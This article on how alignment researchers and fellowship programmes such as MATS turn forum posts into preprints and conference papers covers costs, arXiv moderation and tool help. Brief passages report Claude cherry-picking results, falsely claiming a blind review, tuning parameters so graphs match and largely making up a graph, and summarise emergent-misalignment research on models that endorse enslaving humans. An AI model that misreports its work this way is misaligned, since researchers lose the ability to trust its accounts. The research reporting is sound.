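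A preprint still takes time to write. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AI to take off within two years might think the field needs to act and "can't be standing around writing". Someone with that forecast should discount any benefit that arrives after those two years, including most later citations and much of the field's slow acceptance of an idea. But the argument also applies to long forum posts, though not to a paper that could change what an AI company does next month.

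The wait for formal publication may also get shorter. The editors of *An Alignment Journal* hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, though they don't expect to be that fast at first. Even a month is long for a measurement of the newest model, so it would still be better to release such results first as posts or preprints.

### What the laboratories post

Some researchers at large AI companies still use the forum for informal work, even though their companies have their own websites and plenty of people who know how to write papers. In a LessWrong thread about OpenAI's new alignment blog, a commenter suggested that Google DeepMind might start something similar. A member of DeepMind's safety team replied that they mostly posted their informal work, such as their interpretability updates, to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

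The DeepMind researcher didn't think a separate site would do much for readers. It would mainly attach the company's brand to a post, which helps the company's reputation and may bring the post more readers. But a brand is a "symmetric weapon" that helps weak research as much as strong research. The researcher considered that extra reach a drawback for informal work. The commenter found this convincing and withdrew the suggestion. When asked whether OpenAI could also copy its blog posts to the forum, an OpenAI employee in the thread promised that it would.

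If an author turns a tentative post into a preprint with an abstract and two columns, the work looks more authoritative, although nobody has checked it further. Conference acceptance is different because reviewers have at least read the paper, even if hastily. An author who wants readers to treat a result as provisional has a good reason to leave it on the forum.

DeepMind's researchers leave some work on the forum but also publish papers. For one paper, on a training method called MONA, they wrote two accompanying posts, one on LessWrong for people heavily involved in AI safety and one on the company's Medium blog for machine-learning researchers with some interest in the subject. They choose the outlet to suit the work and its readers, so their practice supports leaving informal results on the forum but not avoiding papers altogether.

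Company researchers also have less freedom than independent ones, and posting on the forum doesn't necessarily get them around the restrictions. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff searched both papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances and had little to do with rigour. For these researchers, getting company approval may be a bigger obstacle than the format.

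## Posting first and submitting later, as fellowship programmes do it

Byrnes and Manheim agree that a preprint is often worth the trouble, but disagree about what should follow it. A middle position is to put off that decision. The author posts a result on the forum while it is still rough, turns it into a preprint if it holds up under the comments, submits it to a workshop, and submits to a full conference only if the work merits it. Fellowships such as MATS work roughly this way, although their projects often take the steps out of order.

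### Deciding one step at a time

In Manheim's version, the author of a preprint submits it to a journal and decides after the reviews whether to finish. This can take less work than it sounds, because much of the work of journal publication comes after the first reviews, when the author has to run extra analyses and answer each referee. An author who stops after the reviews gets the criticism without doing the revisions. But the referees have still spent their time. If many authors submitted with no firm intention of finishing, they would take up the time of reviewers who know alignment well, and Farquhar already thinks there are too few of those.

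Posting first lets researchers see which results hold up before they write papers. If ten researchers each have a finished post and three of the results deserve a paper, waiting means writing three papers instead of ten. This saves work only if someone can tell which three they are, and a newcomer's post often gets too few comments to settle it. In a fellowship the mentor can make that judgement, so the approach suits fellows better than independent authors without contacts.

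arXiv's rule on position papers closes this route to purely argumentative posts, which have to go straight from the forum to a journal or conference.

### What mentors advise

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and mentors MATS fellows, doesn't expect beginners to publish at first. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), he tells them to spend at most a month on the basics and then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. They can write up anything interesting they find, but he doesn't treat that as a priority. Choosing good questions and writing up results come later, as the projects get bigger.

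His reason is that people learn fastest from quick feedback. A beginner soon finds out whether an experiment works, but may need months to find out whether the question was a good one. At this stage, even the forum post is optional.

Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, thinks researchers should start a paper once they have learned something insightful that they could make clear to someone else. He wants a paper to make one to three specific claims, with strong evidence for each. By that standard, a project with a few curious results and no settled claim isn't ready for a paper, though the researchers could still report them in a forum post.

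Nanda also thinks a post can be useful after the paper exists. The standard paper format rewards what authors can defend rigorously, so their hunches and practical lessons tend to get lost. He likes to put these in an appendix or an accompanying blog post.

For conferences, he advises his mentees to spend most of the project doing the best science they can and to package it for reviewers only near the end. He recommends switching to writing about a month before the deadline. If the packaging makes the paper worse, they can reverse those changes before uploading it to arXiv. He thinks that in AI safety, doing work people respect matters more than getting into conferences, but accepts that a first-author conference paper can help a new researcher's career.

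Manheim wants formal publication for the referees' criticism, whereas Nanda has a low opinion of peer review as a way of finding the truth and tells authors to get criticism from mentors and colleagues while the paper is still an outline. A fellow with a good mentor can follow Nanda's advice, but someone working alone has more reason to follow Manheim's. Nanda's experience is mostly in mechanistic interpretability, where many experiments are quick and cheap. A researcher whose experiments take months has much less room for throwaway projects.

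### Why this order suits a fellowship

Most fellowships end before a conference could decide on their fellows' papers. The main MATS programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, according to its *Summer 2025* page, whereas conference review usually takes three or four months. Fellows also have to find a project first. One fellow from the winter 2026 programme recalled that their team spent about five of its twelve weeks exploring ideas, though most teams seemed to take two weeks or less. Fellows on such short programmes can expect to have published little more than a forum post, or at best a preprint, by the last day.

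Posting early also lets other people know what a team is working on. The same fellow avoided two dead ends after learning in casual conversation with other fellows that someone else was already pursuing those ideas. Researchers elsewhere don't hear these conversations, but a rough post could save them the same trouble months before a paper would.

Fellows have help that many forum authors lack. They can expect to meet a mentor for at least an hour a week, and the mentor often becomes a co-author. MATS's *Summer 2022* page lists "A Toy Model of Universality", a paper about whether different neural networks learn to solve a problem in the same way. Its first author, Bilal Chughtai, was a fellow, and Nanda was one of his two co-authors. MATS also employs research managers, who keep projects on track and help with deadlines. During the 2024 extension, they supported scholars writing conference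 papers. Manheim worried that many forum authors had never learned to write a paper, and a fellowship is a good place to learn.

Many fellows also need something to show employers. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported that over 60% of scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the programme. Yet mentors thought 77% of the 56 scholars they assessed could produce a first-author paper at a top conference. If the mentors were right, many of these scholars were capable of writing such a paper but hadn't yet had time to do it.

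MATS ran an extension from April to July 2024 to give 36 scholars more time. Almost all of them joined because they wanted to continue their research. They generally felt that they had only just built up momentum in the ten-week main programme and were far from having publishable results. During the extension they finished their experiments and wrote papers, and many said it was often the only part of the fellowship in which they produced work that outsiders could assess.

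Extensions have become longer since then. For autumn 2026, MATS offers six-month extensions by default, and fellows can later apply for six more months. It arranges $7,680 a month for living costs and housing and $8,000 a month for computing, or about $94,000 per fellow over six months, though this money pays for new research as well as for finishing papers.

### What the programmes require and count

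MATS doesn't require fellows to write a paper. Under the autumn 2026 terms, it asks them for a report midway through the programme on the danger their project addresses, how the work would help, and what they will deliver. By the end, fellows should have "a tangible research output", which in past cohorts has involved presenting at a symposium. The summer 2025 programme had 98 fellows and ended with ten short talks and a poster session covering every project.

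MATS also counts more than papers as output. Its list of work by alumni includes "SolidGoldMagikarp", a LessWrong post by Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins about odd strings of text that made GPT models behave unexpectedly. MATS records 18 citations for the post and 144 for the universality paper. Most entries on its research page are papers, but the page also includes an essay by Sanjana Iyer on how a society could distribute wealth after AI has replaced human labour.

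The purpose of LASR Labs, a London fellowship, is for participants to write an academic-style paper in teams of three or four with a supervisor. LASR Labs reports that NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers from 2024. Four of the five groups from 2023 also had papers accepted, at NeurIPS workshops or ICLR. Nine groups out of ten is a very good record, but the 2024 acceptances were all at workshops, which are usually easier to get into than main conferences.

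The figures for MATS are larger and harder to interpret. On its application page, MATS claims more than 215 research publications in four years, with over 17,000 citations. An earlier notice for summer 2026 applicants listed more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations from 446 fellows. Neither total separates preprints from accepted papers, so applicants can't use them to work out how often a project gets beyond arXiv.

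MATS gave a partial breakdown for the 2024 extension. About 75% of the scholars (27 of 36) published their results as a paper, a forum post or a codebase. MATS gives a figure of 57% for peer-reviewed work but defines it in two ways. In one place it is the share of those 27 scholars who had work accepted at a conference (about 15 people), and in another it is the share of the whole cohort with a peer-reviewed paper (about 21). So roughly 6 to 12 of the scholars who published had only a post, code or an unreviewed paper. These numbers are rough because only 18 scholars answered the follow-up survey.

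A later MATS analysis, *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, gives publication rates by cohort. It assigns each fellow to the last cohort they attended, so readers can compare fellows who took the extension with those who didn't.

| MATS cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
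| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

Across these four cohorts, 75% of the fellows who took the extension had at least one publication, compared with 59% of the others. The extra months probably explain only part of the gap, because MATS doesn't choose extension fellows at random. In 2024, applicants needed their mentor's endorsement and a good research plan, and people with a promising result had the most reason to apply.

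The newest cohort in the analysis, the ninth, had only about six months to publish, and 12 of its 87 fellows had a publication by then. Most new fellows will therefore spend their first months after the programme without a paper, and a forum post may be the only public evidence of their work.

### Three projects and their release dates

Contrastive activation addition, a way of changing a language model's behaviour while it runs, is the closest example of the middle position. It extended an earlier technique by Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose August 2023 paper appears on the MATS research page. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Turner's team took the activations for a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations while it was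 writing, which shifted the tone of its output.

Nina Rimsky (now Nina Panickssery), a MATS fellow in summer 2023, used many pairs instead of one. Each pair contained the same question with two answers, only one of which showed the behaviour she wanted to control. If *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ are the activations for the two answers, the steering vector is the average of *a*⁺ − *a*⁻ over all the pairs. Averaging removes much of what is specific to any single question.

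In late July 2023 she posted her first results on LessWrong. She had built a vector from examples of sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear, and found that it also changed a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. She posted results for a chat model in August. The preprint, written with five co-authors, followed in December. It covered seven behaviours and compared the method with prompting and further training. She and her co-authors published a linkpost in January 2024 and presented the paper that August at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists it as one of the conference's Outstanding Papers.

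Forum readers could try the idea more than four months before the preprint and about a year before the conference. Rimsky could publish a narrow result while it was new, then test how widely the method worked before making a formal claim. Comments on the post may have helped, but the extra months and co-authors could explain the paper's broader tests just as well.

"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" (2025) was submitted to a conference before it was posted on the forum. Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues, including the MATS mentors Alex Cloud and Alexander Turner, studied how to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Existing methods often only hide the knowledge, and a little retraining brings it back. The team trained a new model to copy the outputs of a model treated with such a method. The new model learned the visible behaviour but little of the hidden knowledge.

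The NeurIPS deadline was in mid-May 2025. The preprint appeared in early June, the forum post followed about a week later, and the team presented the paper at the conference in December. Forum readers got a finished result, with full methods, about six months before the conference, while the reviewers were still reading it. Comments on the forum post came too late to change the submission, though the authors could still use them for the final version. Late feedback matters less when the main experiments are already complete.

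"Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment" (2025) began as a follow-up to a February 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, which MATS also lists. Betley's team had trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it then behaved badly on unrelated subjects too, for example by asserting that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, including Nanda, wanted simpler examples that other researchers could study, much as biologists study fruit flies. They got the same effect, even in very small models, by training on bad medical advice and other harmful advice.

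They put the preprint on arXiv in mid-June 2025 and a post on LessWrong three days later. An ICML workshop accepted the paper that summer. In July they posted an update on the forum about why a model trained on bad medical advice became worse in general, when it could have learned to give bad advice only about medicine. They found that they could produce the narrow version only by penalising the model for changing its behaviour on other subjects, and that the general version was more stable. A full paper on this question went on arXiv in February 2026 and appeared at ICLR that year.

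The July post let the team report the new finding about seven months before the preprint that covered it in full. Other groups working on emergent misalignment, a fast-moving area, could use the finding in the meantime, and the team could label it as unfinished work.

All three projects succeeded, so a new fellow can't use them to estimate how often a rough post leads to a conference paper. The middle position should save the most work when comments show that a result isn't worth writing up, but none of the three is an example of this. A project dropped at that stage leaves only a forum post, and few people would think to trace its history.

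### Deadlines and unfinished work

A conference deadline can determine what a fellow studies. The 2024 extension started on 1 April, about seven weeks before NeurIPS papers were due on 22 May. MATS found that such deadlines "tend to be important milestones for scholars and shape their approach and focus". A fellow with seven weeks left has good reason to choose an experiment that will certainly produce a graph over a harder question that might produce nothing.

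MATS saw the deadlines as mainly helpful. Its research managers noticed that scholars tend to concentrate on hands-on tasks, and thought many would benefit from planning their projects around conference dates. This is plausible for someone who would otherwise keep running experiments indefinitely. But MATS didn't compare the questions scholars chose with those they would have chosen without a deadline. Scholars split evenly between falling short of, meeting and exceeding their initial goals, which doesn't show whether the deadlines helped.

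Nanda's advice to leave the packaging until the last month offers some protection, but only if the project is long enough. A scholar who began something new on 1 April 2024 and switched to writing a month before the NeurIPS deadline would have had about three weeks for research. Most extension scholars had more time because they were continuing earlier work. Longer extensions should also help, because a fellow who stays six months or a year can skip one deadline, post early results on the forum, and submit to the next conference.

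Deadlines create a different problem for anyone who wants to use a workshop as a test. In 2024 the deadline for ICML's mechanistic interpretability workshop was 29 May, a week after the one for NeurIPS, so a scholar who waited for the workshop's decision before submitting to NeurIPS would have missed the NeurIPS deadline. Authors can submit to both, since workshops are usually non-archival. ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel* page lists a paper on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's activations into understandable parts, at both an ICML workshop and NeurIPS in 2024. The NeurIPS deadline was about two months before the ICML workshop took place, so the workshop meeting couldn't have informed the decision to submit. It gave the authors an early audience and something to show if NeurIPS rejected the paper.

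A workshop paper can also end a project too soon. The fellow has a publication, the programme can add one to its total, and the rewards for finishing the remaining work are less obvious. Someone who has left for a job may have no time to finish it. According to MATS, about five months after the 2024 extension, 33% of the scholars were doing independent research and 22% were pursuing PhDs. These people could return to an unfinished project more easily than those who had moved to a company or were still looking for work.

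No programme reports how many workshop papers were later expanded, so the size of this loss is unknown. ML Anthology lists another of Nanda's papers, written with Cody Rushing, at both an ICLR workshop and the main ICML conference in 2024, and the emergent misalignment team also went from a workshop to ICLR. Nanda co-authored both papers and had a permanent research job, so he could keep a project going after a fellowship ended. A fellow whose mentor has moved on to the next cohort is more likely to stop at the workshop, even if the work is unfinished.

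## The time and money it takes to turn a post into a paper

A fellow about to start a job is more likely to leave a project as a forum post if turning it into a paper would take weeks. Authors who have converted posts report that the work took anywhere from less than an hour to about 150 hours. Their figures differ mostly because they counted different tasks.

### What the work consists of

Some of the tasks change the content. Forum writers can assume that their readers followed recent discussion, so an author adapting a post for outsiders has to restructure it, define its terms and put the main claims near the beginning. To write a related-work section, which explains how the result fits with earlier research, the author has to read papers that may not have been mentioned on the forum. The author may also need to fill a gap in the argument or run another experiment.

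Extra experiments can cost far more than everything else. The fellow who described the winter 2026 MATS programme recalled a computing budget of about $1,000 per fellow per week. A few fellows who trained models by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, spent over $40,000 in three months. Those sums covered whole projects, but even one extra training run for a paper could easily cost more than the typesetting.

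Other tasks change only the post's form. Most machine-learning authors use LaTeX, a typesetting system that lays out pages from marked-up text, so someone has to move the post into a LaTeX template and fix whatever breaks. To submit to arXiv, an author then chooses a subject category, uploads the files, and enters the title, abstract and authors. One author can do this for everyone, because arXiv sends out a password that co-authors use to claim the paper.

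Citations and figures can involve both clerical work and research. Turning a post's links into the reference list a paper needs, with names, titles and years, is clerical, but finding papers the post should have cited is research. Redrawing a screenshot as a neat diagram changes only how it looks, while a new graph may contain a result that wasn't in the post.

During peer review, authors also have to write a reply to the reviewers, called a rebuttal, and often run new experiments to support it. After a rejection, they also have to fit the paper to another venue's rules.

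### What authors have reported

Issa Rice kept the best record of the hours involved. With Manheim's help, Rice turned a forum post into an arXiv paper about why people work on highly reliable agent designs, a mathematical approach to AI safety. Rice logged 89 hours on the conversion, and Manheim guessed his own time at another 20 to 60, for a total of roughly 109 to 149 hours. The total surprised Manheim, who had earlier estimated about 100.

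The other figures come from Manheim's account of two more projects and from the discussion of Brauner's post. The projects were the paper on Goodhart's law and a report compiled from a series of posts by MTAIR, a project that modelled the arguments about risk from advanced AI. David Holmes, who had 28 papers on arXiv, described how long he takes to submit one. Nanda was paying someone to typeset a post on grokking, which is when a neural network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples.

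| Source | Cost | What it covers | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes | Under 15 minutes | Submitting a finished paper to arXiv | Usual time, from memory |
| Brauner | Under an hour | Making a PDF of a post that already reads like a paper, and submitting it | Best-case estimate |
| Nanda | About $200 | Moving one post into LaTeX | Price paid |
| Manheim, MTAIR report | A few dozen hours, costing a couple of thousand dollars | Editing existing posts into one report, without LaTeX or redrawn diagrams | Estimate from memory |
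| Manheim, Goodhart's law paper | About 100 hours | Extending the argument, typesetting, diagrams and polishing, by several people | Estimate from memory |
| Rice | 89 hours | Rice's share of converting one post | Logged |
| Manheim, same paper as Rice | 20 to 60 hours | Manheim's share | Estimate from memory |

These figures could all apply to one paper. A researcher might spend 100 hours extending the argument, pay someone $200 to put the result into LaTeX, and upload it in 15 minutes. Holmes's figure doesn't contradict Rice's, and it would mislead only an author who thought it covered the whole job.

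Brauner's estimate is easier to dispute, because it applies only to a post that needs no rewriting. In a reply to Manheim, Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong developer, said his impression was that the advice to make a PDF and submit it might work on rare occasions but was "basically false in practice". Nanda submitted a PDF, then paid for a LaTeX version, and arXiv rejected both.

The time and money needed depend heavily on what the author already has. MTAIR had taken at least 1,000 hours, and Manheim thought it was closer to 3,000, so editing the report added only a few per cent. Rice guessed that the writing itself took less than 20 hours for the original post, so the conversion took at least five times as long. That comparison overstates the relative effort of the conversion, because Rice had done most of the reading and thinking behind the post while working on MTAIR. Manheim guessed that the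 post took up to 50 hours. He also estimated that the discussion around the original Goodhart post took about 50 hours, which he didn't count as part of the conversion.

Only Rice kept a log. Manheim worked on all three of the larger projects in the table, so they are not independent examples, and his usual way of working may explain some of the similarity between the two papers. All three projects are also mainly conceptual.

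### The extra cost of peer review

The three larger projects produced preprints, so none of their hours went to rebuttals or resubmission. Surveys in other sciences give some idea of how much clerical work those steps involve.

LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Scientific sinkhole*, asked 372 researchers how long they spent formatting papers for journals, excluding writing, editing and statistical analysis. The median was 14 hours per paper from first submission to publication, and the median cost was $477 in wages. Initial formatting took a median of four hours, and papers typically needed two submissions. Respondents reported their own times. Most (60%) were in Canada, and many probably worked in health research, like the survey's organisers.

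Jiang, Lerrigo and colleagues (2019), in *The high resource impact of reformatting requirements for scientific papers*, surveyed biomedical authors in the United States. Of the 206 who replied, 118 had sent their paper to more than one journal. About 65% of those 118 spent at least one to three working days on reformatting alone, over all their resubmissions. In about half the cases, reformatting delayed resubmission by more than two weeks. Respondents found journals' online forms especially tedious, but most said that adjusting the references took little time.

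A single resubmission can be quicker. *Saving time and money in biomedical publishing* (2023) cites one estimate of about four hours for the submitting author and others ranging from one hour to 14 or more. Resubmitting can take much longer if the next journal has a lower word limit, because the author has to decide what to cut.

Machine-learning authors probably spend less time on formatting than the researchers in these surveys. The main conferences supply LaTeX templates, and an author can often move a paper from one to another by changing a few files and trimming it to the new page limit. The rebuttal is likely to take longer. Reviewers may ask for a comparison with another method, and the authors often have only a week or so to run it. The surveys left out this work, so their 14 hours is not an estimate of the extra time it takes to submit a preprint to a conference.

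### What the hours mean for a fellow

Suppose that one fellow does all the work that Rice and Manheim did between them, during a twelve-week programme. The winter 2026 fellow thought most people worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and some of the weekend, so 60 hours a week is a reasonable assumption. The programme then contains 12 × 60 = 720 hours, and the conversion takes

109 ÷ 720 ≈ 15% to 149 ÷ 720 ≈ 21%

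of the time, or about two weeks. If the fellow spends the first five weeks looking for a project, as that fellow's team did, only 420 hours remain, and the conversion takes 26% to 35% of them. A six-month extension at the same pace would have about 1,560 hours, and the share would fall to 7% to 10%.

Manheim thought much of the conversion time had gone into worthwhile additions. If half of the hours improve the content, the fellow spends only 55 to 75 hours on changes to form, which is 8% to 10% of the twelve weeks. Improving the content also takes 55 to 75 hours, which the fellow should compare with spending the same time on other research.

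Either share of the twelve weeks can be used as *f*, the fraction of time lost to papers, in the calculation based on Byrnes's argument. If all of the conversion counts as lost time, the paper has to make the result 18% to 26% more valuable. If half of the hours would have been worth spending anyway, 8% to 12% is enough. Both figures are far below the doubling that Byrnes's worst case requires, though he was thinking of conference papers, which take longer.

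A MATS extension provides $7,680 a month for living costs and housing, or about $30 an hour for a fellow who works 60 hours a week. At that rate, 109 to 149 hours cost about $3,200 to $4,400. Paying a typesetter $200 is worthwhile if it saves the fellow more than about seven hours, which it easily could for someone who has never used LaTeX. But most of the cost would remain, because a typesetter can't extend the argument.

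### Export tools and hired help

Several people tried to automate the formatting before language models could do it. In the discussion under Brauner's post, a LessWrong developer said he had nearly finished a feature that would export a forum post as an academic-looking PDF, but had shelved it after running into a problem. He offered to finish it if enough people were interested. He planned to use Pandoc, a free program that converts documents between formats, and tidy up the results by hand. Several commenters were enthusiastic, and one later asked when it might be ready.

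Another commenter had written a short script that downloaded a LessWrong post and converted it to a PDF with Pandoc. It worked well enough for about six months of reading posts on paper, but an author would have to fix flaws that a reader can tolerate.

Some commenters wanted the LaTeX source as well as the PDF. One explained that the language of a LessWrong post is very different from what they would use in an academic paper, so they would need to edit the text after exporting it. An exporter can give such an author a better starting point, but they would still have to rewrite the text.

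Authors can also hire someone to do the formatting. Brauner had worked with a freelancer who made publications look good in LaTeX, and thought the communications staff at FAR.AI could probably help too. Byrnes paid someone to write scripts that turned his long series of posts on brain-like AI into a PDF using Typst, a newer alternative to LaTeX. Most of the cost of such scripts is upfront, so they make more sense for a long series than for a single post.

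### Language models

Rice, Manheim and Nanda gave figures for work done before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Language models can now do some of that work, but no alignment author seems to have published how long it takes to convert a post with one. The closest reports come from people using models on other research papers.

Language models are most useful for formatting. *Claude Code for the Working Mathematician* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, is good at fixing LaTeX errors, such as a diagram that stops the document from compiling. Claude can also make a small correction when told exactly what is wrong and where to look. But the paper is generally critical of Claude's prose, which tends to be wordy and to emphasise the wrong points. An author converting a post might therefore let a model handle the template and diagrams but write the introduction without it.

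Models can also help with figures. The winter 2026 MATS fellow had Claude maintain a script that produced interactive graphs, and asked for changes in plain English. The fellow found Claude much less reliable at checking research. It would call a dataset good after barely looking at it, or claim to have run a blind review when the file name revealed the answer. It also cherry-picked results and made claims that the experiments didn't support. An author who asks a model to confirm that a paper matches the original post therefore can't rely on its answer alone.

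The most detailed account comes from physics. In *Vibe physics*, a guest post on Anthropic's website, Schwartz (2026) described supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical calculation and the paper about it. He limited himself to written instructions and never edited a file. The paper took two weeks instead of the year he would have expected, and went through more than 110 drafts. Claude had a complete LaTeX draft by the third day, so most of the two weeks came after that.

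Schwartz spent 50 to 60 hours supervising Claude and found that it had adjusted parameters to make graphs match instead of looking for the underlying error. At one point it could find no more mistakes in its own work, even though it had largely made up a convincing graph with uncertainty bands. He concluded that the checking needed an expert. Converting a forum post is easier because the results already exist and the author knows them, and newer models may also make fewer of these errors. The author still has to compare every number and claim in the draft with the original, and small changes are harder to notice in a fluent draft.

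### Checking the references

References need the closest checking, because a forum post usually has too few and its author will be tempted to ask a model for more. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that they invented references only when asked to cite. They produced no formal references in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for citations. When three or more models independently gave the same reference, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6%. Asking several models is therefore a useful filter, but about one in 20 of the references they agree on would still be wrong.

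A reference to a real paper can also be wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented papers from real ones cited with the wrong authors, year or other details. Searching for the title will catch most invented papers, but the author has to open the record to check the details. Someone also has to read the relevant part of the paper to confirm that it supports the sentence citing it.

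Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured how often invented references reach the public. They tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against large databases. Some real references always fail to match, so they counted only the increase over the failure rate from before language models became common. By August 2025, invented references made up an estimated 0.39% of all references on arXiv, whose moderators catch only a minority of them. They were more common in papers by small teams and less experienced authors. Many fellows and independent researchers fit that description, so they have particular reason to check their references.

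Zhao and colleagues also found that invented references were usually scattered thinly through papers whose other references were real. This makes spot checks unreliable. If two of a paper's 40 references are invented and the author checks five at random, the chance of missing both is

(35 × 34) ÷ (40 × 39) ≈ 76%.

Checking all 40 references at five minutes each takes a little over three hours, and longer if the author reads enough of each paper to see whether it supports the claim. An author who starts from links already in the post has less to check, because those sources exist and the author has presumably read them. The model then only has to format the citation details.

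Neither Rice nor Manheim recorded how many hours they spent on each task, so nobody can calculate how much time a model would have saved them. If purely formal work took a third of their time and a model halved it, they would have saved 18 to 25 hours, minus the time spent checking its output. A model that also helped with the related work would have saved more time, but checking its output would have taken longer.

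An empirical paper could take quite different amounts of time and money. A post about an experiment may already have its methods, graphs and results in roughly the order a paper needs, which leaves less to rewrite. But if a reader asks whether the effect also appears in a larger model, the author may have to pay for more computing and wait for the results, even if a language model can edit the text quickly.

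## What arXiv, workshops and conferences accept

Neel Nanda submitted his grokking post to arXiv twice, and the moderators rejected it both times. He first uploaded a PDF printed from the web page, and they replied that arXiv doesn't accept that type of content, which they listed as "Blog post". He then paid to have the post typeset in LaTeX, but they rejected that version too, without giving a reason. Nanda gave up for the moment and said the episode was evidence against the idea that putting posts on arXiv is easy.

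The research probably wasn't the problem. One commenter reported that Thomas Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, seemed to think well of the analysis, and blamed the formatting. Nanda and four co-authors later developed the work into "Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability", which went on arXiv in January 2023 and appeared at ICLR that year. The paper introduced ways to measure a network's progress towards the general rule before its test scores improve. By then the content, format and list of authors had all changed, so it isn't clear which change satisfied the moderators.

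arXiv rejected the book-length PDF of Steven Byrnes's series on brain-like AI without explanation, and he put it on OSF, a free repository run by the Center for Open Science. He was reluctant to guess why it was rejected but listed three possible reasons: the PDF had a single column and wasn't in LaTeX; the tone was casual and some of the pictures were jokes; and it combined several fields without much mathematics.

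### Why some posts get through

David Manheim had no trouble with any of his submissions, including the one he now regrets.

| Work | What the author sent to arXiv | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda's grokking post | Web page printed to PDF | Refused as a blog post |
| The same post | LaTeX version | Refused, no reason given |
| Nanda and co-authors' grokking paper | Conference-style paper with new measurements | Accepted |
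| Byrnes's series | Book-length PDF with one column | Refused, no reason given |
| Manheim's MTAIR report | Edited report with screenshots as diagrams, not in LaTeX | Accepted |
| Rice and Manheim's paper | Rewritten post in LaTeX, with citations and new diagrams | Accepted |
| Manheim's paper on "dynamic safety envelopes" | Paper he later called poorly researched | Accepted |

Formatting can't explain all of these results. The moderators accepted the MTAIR report with its screenshots but refused Nanda's typeset post. Another author in the same discussion made a Word document look like a LaTeX paper and had no trouble, but suspected the result depended on the moderator. arXiv's first refusal may also have hurt Nanda's second attempt, because arXiv warns authors to expect closer scrutiny after it declines their work.

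An author's record also affects how closely arXiv checks a paper. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, said that an established author's next paper usually passes unless something raises a concern, while new authors get a closer look. Moderators mostly glance at the title and abstract, and often know the people involved. David Holmes, whose 28 papers had never been delayed, is the kind of author this system lets through quickly. He had also never submitted to the computer science section, so his experience is weak evidence of a newcomer's chances there.

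Manheim's experience is more encouraging for independent researchers. He had posted papers without an affiliation and didn't recall mentioning his doctorate. He thought moderators were unlikely to flag alignment work that had over 25 upvotes on the Alignment Forum or 100 on LessWrong. However, moderators refused Nanda's post even though it was popular enough to meet that standard.

arXiv's moderation also seems to have become stricter. In *moderating principles* (2022), a moderator who had spent 22 years on arXiv's computational linguistics papers wrote that a preprint repository exists for "open distribution, not vetting", and that arXiv had essentially no quality control beyond checking that documents were scholarly. Under the present rules, moderators may decline a paper that lacks originality or significance, or needs a lot of revision. The rules also call for carefully prepared figures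 and references and a sufficiently neutral tone, so a series with jokes in it could have a problem.

arXiv typically refuses some common kinds of forum post, however well the author formats them. *Policies for specific content types* lists several kinds of work it typically refuses, including opinion pieces, proposals for future research (such as research agendas), course projects, undergraduate research and very short work. Many useful forum posts are very short. arXiv does accept long work, even whole books, if it is self-contained research of interest to professionals.

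### Hendrycks's rule of thumb

Dan Hendrycks, who gave forum authors the most detailed advice, suggested that a post should represent more than 300 hours of work. He said moderators had reminded some professors that arXiv would probably reject papers at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project. He concluded that hard work, a suitable topic and correct formatting weren't enough, and that a researcher's first project usually wouldn't meet arXiv's standard.

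Manheim's work with Issa Rice is a clear counterexample to the figure of 300 hours, because they report spending under 200 hours on the post and the conversion together. Rice's earlier reading and thinking would add to that, but an author can't easily count such hours and a moderator can't see them.

Hendrycks gave this advice partly because he worried that if forum users submitted half-formed thoughts to arXiv, they would annoy the moderators and make it harder for the field to reach machine-learning researchers. The 300-hour figure makes more sense as a guideline for avoiding this than as a prediction of what moderators will accept.

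Holmes would put conceptual and philosophical work mainly in arXiv's Computers and Society category (cs.CY). He said technical work on deep learning shouldn't go only in Artificial Intelligence (cs.AI), and usually belongs in Machine Learning (cs.LG), Computer Vision (cs.CV) or Computation and Language (cs.CL), depending on the subject. He also advised listing a paper in as few extra categories as possible, because the moderators of each category listed can examine it.

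Hendrycks also recommended using the standard format of a conference such as ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. He thought this ruled out exporting posts automatically, because a post converted to LaTeX is still written as a blog post. Nanda's second refusal supports this view.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

arXiv has made submission harder in four ways since this advice appeared, mainly because language models have made papers so easy to produce.

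The computer science section's peer-review rule for position papers and review articles (surveys of other people's research) came first, on 31 October 2025. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and described the change as stricter enforcement of an old rule. Moderators had previously made exceptions for articles of academic interest by researchers they knew. Authors must now include proof of successful peer review when they submit.

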